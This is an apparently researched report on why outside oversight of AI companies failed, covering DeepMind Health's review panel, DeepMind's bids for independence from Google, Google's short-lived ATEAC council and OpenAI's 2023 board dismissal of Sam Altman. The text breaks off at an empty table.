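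DeepMind Health also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything about their findings outside the annual report, so that it could respond, and the panel agreed. The restriction was small, because the company could not block publication. But in 2017 the reviewers had said they could speak to the press "however and whenever we wish", and now they would have to wait at least a week to publish a warning.

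The new terms made the panel more formal but gave it no more power. The company gained a clear veto over new members and still did not have to follow the panel's recommendations.

### Could Alphabet undo the promises?

In June 2018 the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet, its owner, later told it to do something it had promised not to do, and what a new chief executive could change. The panel acknowledged that the law and the NHS contracts would still apply, but it was concerned that the promises that went beyond them could "all be ended".

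For example, the panel wanted to know what DeepMind Health meant by the statement on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, and whether people could rely on it. A research project on breast cancer screening was already going to use Google's cloud storage, which some readers might see as breaking that promise. The panel thought the storage was secure but wanted the company to explain the promise in simple language.

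The panel also worried that DeepMind Health, which charged little or nothing for its early work, had not said how it would eventually earn revenue. The panel saw no sign of plans to sell data or use it for advertising. But according to Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*, Huppert warned that without a commitment to a business model, Alphabet might push the company to use its access to data to make monopoly profits.

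DeepMind Health's reply avoided the main question. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would look for ways to clarify its "binding legal frameworks". He stressed that the trusts controlled their data. This point was relevant to data protection, but the panel had asked about promises that were not legally binding. King did not mention Alphabet or propose any way to strengthen the unit's separation from it. DeepMind's founders were in separate talks seeking independence from Google for the whole laboratory, so King may have had little to offer.

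In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Action needed now to increase public trust in use of AI*, DeepMind kept the unit's research side at first, and in September 2019 Google launched Google Health to bring together health research from across the company and its subsidiaries, including DeepMind Health.

The transfer did not by itself breach the NHS contracts or show that Google had misused patient data. But it showed that the panel had asked a good question, because DeepMind Health's separation from Google had depended on Alphabet's willingness to maintain it. The panel had depended on the same willingness, since it was one of the company's voluntary commitments.

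### Why the panel closed

Techzine reported that a DeepMind spokesman had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for the future. Huppert also attributes the closure to the reorganisation, writing in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the panel's work ended with DeepMind Health, after two and a half years.

This explanation is plausible, because the panel was set up to review a unit that no longer existed in the same form, but it does not explain why nothing replaced the panel. Google could have given it new terms of reference or created a similar body for its own health work. Huppert says that neither of the teams that inherited DeepMind Health's work has used an equivalent approach.

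In April 2019, the *Journal* described a more difficult relationship. Reviewers had disagreed with DeepMind about their access to information on its AI research and strategy, whether their recommendations should be binding, and how independent DeepMind could remain from Google. Members had felt blindsided by the announcement of the transfer.

These disputes may have made Google less willing to keep the panel, but there is no direct evidence that it closed the panel to silence criticism. The reorganisation would have required some change in any case. The company made the decision that most affected the panel's work without involving its members, who had no power to delay it.

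### Did freedom to speak reduce access?

According to the *Journal*, some reviewers believed they had learned less because they had not signed non-disclosure agreements. That would fit the friendly-boards model, in which an executive tells less to a board he has reason to fear.

Huppert describes the panel's access much more favourably. He writes that it could see any information it wanted at DeepMind Health except confidential patient data, and that "nothing was off limits". He also thinks the panel's freedom to speak was one of the features that made it more than ethics washing. The security and legal reviews support his account, since the company opened its software, data centre and contracts to experts it had not chosen.

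Huppert accepts that this freedom limited what the panel could be told. In his contribution to *Digital Future(s)* (2020), a collection of essays from Cambridge University's Trust & Technology Initiative, he says that the panel had a right to information within DeepMind Health but could not be told about matters at the Alphabet level that required non-disclosure agreements. His disagreement with the other reviewers is therefore partly about which information mattered, since the panel could see a great deal of what DeepMind Health did but much less of what Alphabet intended to do with it.

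If members had signed non-disclosure agreements, the panel might have learned of the transfer earlier. They could then have objected in private, but not warned hospitals or patients. Without the agreements, they were free to speak publicly but learned of the plan too late for that to be much use. They could not have stopped the transfer in either case, because their advice was not binding and Alphabet had made them no promises.

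A better compromise might have been a narrower agreement that required reviewers to keep specific Alphabet plans secret until a fixed date but let them discuss everything else. Reviewers would have learned more under it only if Alphabet had wanted their advice, and there is little sign that it did.

Huppert judges the experiment "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with several improvements to how DeepMind Health worked, some of which he says continued after the reorganisation. But he does not think it showed that the company was trustworthy. He says it had too little time and too low a profile, and that journalists sometimes treated its open criticism as a hint that it was hiding worse problems. He also asks why the public should have trusted nine people to act on its behalf.

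The panel planned a final report on the lessons it had learned but does not appear to have published one. Huppert's review links to the panel's 2017 and 2018 annual reports but to nothing later. His essay is the closest substitute, though it gives only the chair's view and does not discuss the disputes the *Journal* reported.

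## Why did DeepMind's founders fail to secure lasting independent oversight from Google?

In 2018, while DeepMind Health's panel was asking whether Alphabet could undo the unit's promises, DeepMind's founders were trying to protect the whole laboratory from the same risk. They had wanted this protection since before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Google promised them an ethics board, then discussed giving DeepMind a separate legal structure with independent directors, but ended the talks in 2021. Google owned and funded DeepMind, and the founders never obtained an arrangement that would hold if Google changed its mind.

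### The board promised in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that they set two conditions for selling the company. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board would oversee any AGI.

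The promise of an ethics board seems to have influenced DeepMind's decision to sell to Google. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told *The Guardian* in 2017 that the company chose Google partly because it promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Google had not made the best financial offer. Tallinn added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

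Google, which bought DeepMind for about $600 million, never named the board's members. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, reported that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One of Hodson's sources said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

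A panel that controls a technology is much stronger than one that only gives advice, but this panel had no reported power over anything DeepMind was making at the time. Hodson also does not report who would have decided when AGI had arrived. A company that wanted to avoid the panel could have argued that its latest system was not AGI.

The contract may also have been hard to enforce. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. If Google broke the agreement, the directors deciding whether to sue would have owed their positions to Google. Giving an outside party, such as a charity or the former shareholders, the right to enforce the agreement could have solved this problem. Because the terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether the agreement gave anyone that right.

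### The meeting at SpaceX

An ethics board did meet in August 2015, at the rocket company SpaceX. Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and sat on the board, hosted the meeting. The group also included Suleyman, Google co-founder Larry Page and Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt.

According to Metz and colleagues, Suleyman warned that AI could spread disinformation and put many people out of work, and that the public would blame Google. He thought Google would need to share its wealth with people who lost their jobs. Musk agreed with him, but Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

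The meeting reached no conclusion, which is not surprising given that its members disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve and that the people who would have had to pay for Suleyman's solution were in the room. Musk and Page had also quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in July. Page looked forward to humans merging with intelligent machines, while Musk feared that the machines would destroy humanity.

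In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a laboratory meant to counter Google's lead in AI. This made him a rival of the company he was supposed to oversee and gave Google a legitimate reason to withhold its most sensitive research from its own ethics board. A rule against members founding or funding competing laboratories might have forced Musk to choose between the two roles.

The board never met again. It is unclear whether this was the Ethics Board in the secret agreement, which Hodson described in 2019 as if it still existed.

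### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change who controlled DeepMind. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book based on extensive access to Hassabis, describes their secret effort, called Project Mario. They wanted a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms that usually has little legal force until both sides sign a full contract.

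This would have been a governing board, not an advisory panel. If it decided by simple majority, five of the nine votes would win, so in a dispute between DeepMind's three members and Alphabet's three, each side would need two of the three independents. If the independents decided separately, Alphabet would win half of these disputes when each had an even chance of backing it, and 78% when each had a 70% chance. A slight preference among the independents could therefore decide most disputes, giving whoever chose them a great deal of influence.

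The independents would also have needed someone to explain DeepMind's research to them, and the people best placed to do it worked at DeepMind. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the independents would have held formal authority while the founders kept much of the real authority. The plan would certainly have weakened Google's control, but it is less clear that it would have put DeepMind under strong outside oversight.

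Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google. As the talks dragged on, DeepMind's founders also planned to leave Google with funding from outside investors. Metz and colleagues date an attempt to break away to 2017 and report that Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, who stayed.

A further plan in 2018 came with $15 billion of funding. DeepMind's annual loss rose from £282 million in 2017 to £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At the 2019 rate, the funding would have covered more than 20 years of losses. If losses had kept growing by 30% a year, the average for 2017 to 2019, it would have run out in about eight. An independent DeepMind might then have had to ask Google or another large investor for money, and that investor could have demanded control in return.

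In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended talks about giving the lab more independence. The founders' proposals included a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored various structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

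### Google's case for refusing

Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much Google had invested in the laboratory. This was a reasonable position for an owner, because Alphabet's directors have duties to the company and its shareholders, and Google expected its future products to depend on AI. Under the nine-member plan, Google would have kept paying for the research, but a majority made up of members it had not appointed could have stopped Google from using it.

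Google also doubted the incentives of the independent directors. They would have had no money at stake in Google's success and no voters to answer to. They might have cared more about their reputations or their own projects than about Google or the public. Musk had already shown that an outside overseer could become a competitor within months.

The founders also wanted to keep control of their company, and they did not offer their own overseers the kind of power they wanted over Google. Hodson reports that when Mike Bracken, a member of DeepMind Health's review panel, asked Suleyman to give its members the governance powers of non-executive directors, Suleyman scoffed. Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the exchange, and Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended the panel as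 more radical than Bracken had expected.

These are good reasons to reject a board with control over the whole of DeepMind, but weaker ones to reject all binding outside oversight. A contract could have given outsiders a veto over a short list of uses, such as autonomous weapons, while leaving research and ordinary products to Google. It could also have barred those outsiders from working with competitors. Google would still have given up some control, but much less than under Project Mario.

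Hassabis told Mallaby that he had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He later decided that an oversight board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that it was unrealistic to draw firm lines years in advance. He chose instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be involved when a safety question came up. His doubts about boards may well be sincere, but he reached this view only after Google had resisted independent oversight.

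### Why Google never had to defy a board

Google is not known to have overruled DeepMind's ethics board. The board that met at SpaceX lapsed after one meeting, and the nine-member board never formed. The number of overrides is therefore a misleading measure of Google's record, because an owner that can refuse to create a board, or let one lapse, never needs to reject its decisions in public.

An oversight board needs protection from being closed as much as it needs binding power, because a veto is of little use if the owner can close the board before it votes. The founders would have needed an arrangement that Google could not end alone. The best time to get one was before the sale, when DeepMind could still choose another buyer or stay independent. Hodson says DeepMind had plenty of cash at the time.

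After the sale, the founders' main leverage was that they could resign and take many researchers with them. In Hodson's view, the staff's loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google. But people can use a threat to resign only once, and it weakens when their employer raises their pay. One of Hodson's sources also said that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

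The founders also depended on sympathetic executives. Hodson described Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss and as a supporter of DeepMind's mission. In December 2019 Pichai, who had objected to the founders' plan, replaced him.

### Review inside Google

When the talks ended, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, took over reviewing DeepMind's future work. The Verge described it as reportedly Google's highest review board. Such a council could have better information than outsiders, and its members have the authority to stop a project, so in those respects it may be stronger than DeepMind Health's panel was. But its members work for the company whose decisions they judge, and they have no evident freedom to warn the public.

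DeepMind also became more closely tied to Google's business. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to make faster progress against competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). The combined unit, Google DeepMind, now builds Google's main AI models, called Gemini.

The condition about military use did not last either. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles without those bans. He later said that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. He also said the principles had not changed, because their basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Google judges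 for itself whether it meets that test, whereas an outsider could have checked whether it was obeying a ban.

Internal review can still change a decision. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal had been selected along with others. Records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". This is good evidence that the review process has some influence, but outsiders find such processes hard to assess when the company publicly gives a different reason for its decision.

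Google DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for handling models that could cause severe harm, and internal councils review how the company applies it. None of these arrangements gives an outside body the right to stop a release or a contract.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers worried that the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, but that a Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

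Google does not appear to have pushed Hassabis out. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that he had handed over daily management about a year earlier because he found it unfulfilling. He may still have considerable influence as Alphabet's chief scientist. But a safeguard that consists of one person's role in decisions becomes less certain whenever that person changes jobs.

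### The proposal that went unanswered in 2026

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to create a new oversight body in spring 2026. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and Turner feared Google would accept terms that permitted autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) gives his account of what followed.

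Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with two standards for government contracts. Google's AI would not be allowed to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or to turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both Google and the government, would check compliance with the standard on weapons.

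A seven-member Defense AI Review Body would advise on contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint its members, and Google Cloud, which sells the company's services, would have two seats. Members could not review their own deals, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days.

The review body would have had no veto, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have listed every case in which Google overrode its advice. Other rules addressed the risk that Google would abolish the body, by requiring the company to give notice first and disclose any unresolved breaches the body had found. Google could still have closed it, but staff would have known what it was investigating at the time.

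Turner first suggested that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to members of their teams, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner warned the senior staff that the Pentagon might not wait that long and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He says they never told him what they thought of the proposal.

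Google's agreement with the Pentagon, which became public in late April, allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust safety filters at the government's request. It says the government should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Turner considers the restriction non-binding and has resigned.

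Google disputes that it abandoned its limits. It said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Managers also told employees that giving the government access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

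Refusing would have been seriously risky. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

Turner's essay is one participant's account. He admits that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations and that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. Less than four weeks passed between his message to Hassabis and the news of the deal, a short time for a large company to adopt a new oversight system. The essay therefore does not prove that Google considered and rejected independent oversight, but it does show that an employee could give the chief executive a detailed plan and nobody was obliged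 to answer it before the company signed.

The review body might not have changed the contract even if Google had created it. Its advice would not have been binding, and Google could have waited out the ten-day delay. The body would also have struggled to find out how the military was using Gemini, because Google itself may not see classified uses. The neutral auditor was meant to provide this information, but the Pentagon would have had to agree to an audit.

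Turner's plan also relied heavily on the chief scientist, whom he called its "single root of trust" because whoever held that post would appoint the members. Google announced Dean's departure in August 2026, a little over three months after news of the Pentagon deal, so a successor could soon have been making the appointments.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind employees who were trying to form a union asked for an independent ethics oversight body. Staff protests have worked before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company eventually abandoned it. But current and former employees have told Fortune that staff have less leverage now.

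## Why did Google end its external AI council nine days after announcing it?

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on AI. It ended the council on 4 April, before the first meeting. The immediate cause was a protest by employees and outside researchers against one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council never examined a project or gave an opinion, so the case doesn't show that Google withheld information from it or ignored its advice. It better illustrates the earlier problem of who may legitimately choose a company's overseers.

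### What Google announced

Google created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to help it apply its AI principles, which it had published in June 2018 after protests against Project Maven. According to Google, the council would add outside views to the company's internal reviews, in which senior executives decide questions that might affect several products.

The outside council would consider some of Google's hardest cases, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Besides James, Google chose:

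- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and specialist in AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company
- De Kai, a computer scientist who works on language and music

The council's eight members were to serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times. Google expected little of their time. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, says the first meeting was to last a full day, which was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from her. At that rate, the eight members together would have given Google at most 32 working days.

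Google was vague about what the council would see. Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, said the council would review projects and plans and report on whether any broke the AI principles, but could not veto them (MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019)). In its written announcement, Google promised only that the members' views would "inform" its work. According to Vox's *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019), it was unclear whether Google would consult the council on internal matters at all.

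Bryson's account partly answers this doubt. She writes that Google wanted the council to "stress test" a proposed policy on face recognition at its first meeting, so it did intend to show members some unfinished work. She had planned to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as analyzing their posture, laughter or use of a pen on a tablet. That question could have improved the policy. But Google did not announce any right for members to demand documents, interview staff or find out which projects existed.

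The rules on publication were also vague. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, and it encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work. It did not say who would write the report, or whether members could publicly criticise a particular project. Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, told The Verge for *The problem with AI ethics* that she thought members could not discuss the council's work with the public at all. It was much clearer that DeepMind Health's reviewers were free to speak.

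### From announcement to closure

Critics objected to James and Gibbens on the day of the announcement. Gibbens's company, Trumbull, develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Google employees had spent much of the previous year arguing about military drones. James drew more anger, both for her statements about transgender people and for the Heritage Foundation's positions on LGBTQ rights, immigration and climate change.

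On 30 March Acquisti said he would not join the council. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but that the council was not "the right forum" for that work. He did not mention James and declined to explain further when a reporter asked.

Google employees published a petition for James's removal on 1 April. By 5:30 that afternoon, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). By the end of the next day, the organisers had counted more than 1,600 employees, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. The final number was close to 2,500, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) credits the text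 to 2,476 "Googlers". There was a separate petition against Gibbens.

The signatories argued that AI does the most harm to groups that already face discrimination, and that James opposed protecting some of those groups. One organiser pointed out that some AI systems misidentify transgender people. The signatories thought Google should have put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions.

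On 4 April Google said that "in the current environment" the council could not function as the company had wanted. Google said it would go "back to the drawing board" and find other ways to get outside opinions. It did not mention James or the petition in the statement.

### Were they the wrong members?

Floridi called the decision to ask for James's advice "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). He stayed on the council anyway, because he was not convinced he should resign before trying to make a difference.

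Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, objected instead that the council had only one philosopher, which he compared to a council on AI law with one lawyer. Bryson, however, says that ATEAC was not an ethics board and that its members were supposed to know different things from one another and from Google's staff. Her point about expertise is fair, but Walker had described a body that would judge Google's projects against the company's ethical principles, which is what an ethics board does.

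Bryson thought Google had assembled the council it wanted. After the closure, she asked people at the company how they had chosen the members. They said they had wanted people who knew things Google did not, came from varied backgrounds, spoke bluntly, and were willing to listen and change their minds. If this is accurate, Google was not looking for advisers who would simply agree with it.

James says she would have met the last criterion. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she writes that she had looked forward to testing her thinking on people who disagreed with her, and that the protest denied them the chance to question her. She rejected the charge of bigotry and recalled that white pupils had attacked her when she helped integrate a school in Virginia in 1961. Her critics, however, did not think that courtesy in meetings would make her a suitable judge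 of technology that could harm transgender people or immigrants.

### Who may choose the overseers?

Google might have avoided the protest by choosing less controversial members. DeepMind Health's choice of reviewers had caused no comparable revolt. But even a company that makes uncontroversial choices has to explain why it should choose its own reviewers. "Why do tech companies get to choose their own critics?" asked Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who had resigned over the company's plans for a censored Chinese search engine.

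Google made the question harder to answer by keeping its reasons private. It published the members' credentials but not the criteria that Bryson later described. It also had not told all the members who their colleagues would be before they agreed to serve. Floridi did not know in advance, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). When Bryson finally received the names by email, she was busy and did not look at them right away.

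It was also unclear whether members represented anyone. Google said they would speak only for themselves, and its staff told Bryson that nobody represented a particular class of people. But James had accepted the invitation to offer her "perspective as a conservative leader", and saw it as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. Her critics took her appointment as an endorsement of her views. If members represent groups, a company needs a defensible way to choose which groups to include.

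Each alternative to the company has problems. Employees know the products and may notice harms that executives would prefer to ignore, but the public doesn't elect them, and only a small share of Google's workforce signed the petition. The petitioners wanted representatives of vulnerable communities, who have the most to lose from a bad product, but somebody would still have to decide which communities to include and who could speak for them. James could argue that conservatives were affected too, since her organisation relied on Google's search engine and YouTube, and she was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices.

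Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, suggested using international human rights law as the standard and excluding anyone with a record of discrimination or abuse. This would give the selectors a rule the company had not invented, but they would still have to judge each candidate's record, which was what James and the petitioners disagreed about. Schuett and colleagues recommend letting a board elect its own later members, but that does not settle who should choose the first ones.

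No method of choosing members would have satisfied everyone, but Google could easily have improved on its own by publishing its criteria, inviting nominations and allowing time for objections before confirming anyone. It would then have learned how strongly people opposed James before her appointment could damage the council's reputation.

### What outside experts proposed

After Google closed the council, 14 experts offered their views in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The table lists their most practical suggestions and what each might have changed.

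| Proposal | Who made it | Likely effect on ATEAC |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the selection criteria and the board's responsibilities | Rashida Richardson, AI Now Institute | Google would have had to justify its choices at the start |
| Tell members who else will serve | Ellen Pao, Project Include | Members could have objected privately before the announcement |
| Build the board around trained ethicists | Patrick Lin | More expertise, but no guarantee against a dispute over James |
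| Give the group authority to say no to projects | Sam Gregory | Real influence, and a fiercer contest over membership |
| Replace occasional meetings with more frequent advice | Irina Raicu, Santa Clara University | Members could have followed projects as they changed |
| Pay affected communities to review products | Joy Buolamwini, Algorithmic Justice League | People at risk would have had a direct say |
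| Support employees who stand with vulnerable groups | Anna Lauren Hoffmann, University of Washington | Criticism would not have depended on the council |

Some contributors doubted that any board would solve the problem. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University preferred to strengthen a company's opponents, because nobody on an ethics board has that work as their main job. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine a panel's recommendations stopping a company from doing what the market demanded.

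### Would more power have saved it?

Vox called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and argued that the council could not understand everything Google was doing in four meetings, let alone give detailed guidance. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another technology company over its work on Project Maven, told Press Herald she suspected that companies set up powerless bodies for the publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered such efforts a positive step, though he noted that the chief executive ultimately decides which suggestions to adopt.

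These are good reasons to expect the council would have achieved little, but they do not explain why it ended when it did. The petitioners' main demand was that Google remove James. They objected to Google giving her a respectable platform, which even a powerless council could provide.

The council's lack of power probably made it easier to abandon. No product needed its approval, and no contract or legal trust obliged Google to keep it going. Google lost some credibility by closing it but did not have to change any of its plans.

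If the council had held a veto, the choice of members would have mattered more. Employees who were angry that James might advise Google would hardly have been less angry if she could vote on its products. A company that wants a strong board therefore needs an especially defensible way to choose its members.

### Could a politically mixed council have survived?

James blamed intolerance, writing that Google had given in to "the mentality of a rage mob" and that some of its employees did not want a conservative voice on the council. Google's reference to "the current environment" is compatible with her explanation. Some employees had defended her appointment as a way to broaden the discussion, or as shrewd politics at a time when Republicans were accusing Google of bias. Around the time of the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump, who said they had discussed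 "political fairness". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Google chose James to please the president's party.

The organiser who spoke to MIT Technology Review said that conservatism was not the problem and called James a reactionary who denied that trans people existed. Google could have tested this by replacing James with a conservative who had a different record on LGBTQ rights, but it closed the council instead, so nobody knows whether the protest would have continued.

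Removing James might not have been enough, given the petition against Gibbens and a remark Bryson made while defending her decision to stay. When someone asked whether she was comfortable serving with James, she replied that she knew "worse about one of the other people".

Dismissing James alone would have angered conservatives, while keeping her would have prolonged the revolt. Closing the council let Google avoid openly taking a side, but it did not win over James, who asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against regulation from the left. Bryson was angry for another reason. She had assumed Google had some process for defending its decision or correcting it, and had waited to see which it would do. She told Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", Business Insider reported.

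### The influence of employees

Google's employees had no formal authority over the council, but they changed the company's plans within four days of publishing their petition. They had asked Google to remove one member, and the organisers celebrated when it ended the whole council. Google needed its employees' work and goodwill, which gave them leverage that none of the eight council members could match. Employees had influenced Google over Project Maven for the same reason, and OpenAI's employees had similar leverage in 2023.

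Employees' influence is an unreliable substitute for oversight because they can organise quickly against a public announcement but may never hear about a secret project in another part of the company. Employees who organise also risk their careers. Later in April, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, two organisers of an earlier mass walkout at Google, said the company was retaliating against them. According to The Verge, Whittaker wrote that after the council closed, managers told her that her role would change dramatically and that she could no longer work at the AI Now Institute, a research centre. Google told Fortune (2019) that it regularly reassigned and reorganised staff and that there had been no retaliation.

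## Why did the power to fire the chief executive not protect OpenAI's board?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal power to fire him, which DeepMind Health's reviewers and Google's council lacked. But they could not make the dismissal last, because OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft and the directors had given them little reason to stay.

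### A nonprofit in control of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017 they had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it over the next four years.

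The nonprofit's directors controlled this business. Investors and employees could profit from it, but they could not vote the directors out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told a jury that a nonprofit has no owners, that its directors must pursue its mission, and that one of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

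In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside members were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so Sutskever and all three outside members had to agree.

OpenAI's directors could make binding decisions, which is the obvious remedy when a company ignores an advisory panel. They also had protection that DeepMind's founders never obtained, since no parent company could close their board and no shareholder could replace them. OpenAI is therefore a harder test of this report's argument than any advisory panel.

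The directors still depended on Altman for information. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

### What the directors said they were not told

The most detailed evidence comes from the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. His lawyers used Altman's 2023 dismissal to attack his honesty, and the jury watched recorded testimony from several people involved.

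Toner, an AI policy researcher, testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter, Lopatto reported from the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She had concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

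Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, supported part of this account. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Altman's silence may also have been innocent, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and few people expected it to become so popular.

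McCauley's complaint was broader. She said the directors worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about what senior managers were telling them. They had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman said.

According to Toner, Altman could always find an explanation that made a problem sound harmless. In a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), she said that after years of this, all four directors had concluded they could not believe him. Her account helps explain why the board took so long to use its power to dismiss him.

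Some of the most serious claims at the trial came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, rather than witnesses. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The table compares the evidence for several claims.

| Claim | Who made it | Support and limits |
|---|---|---|
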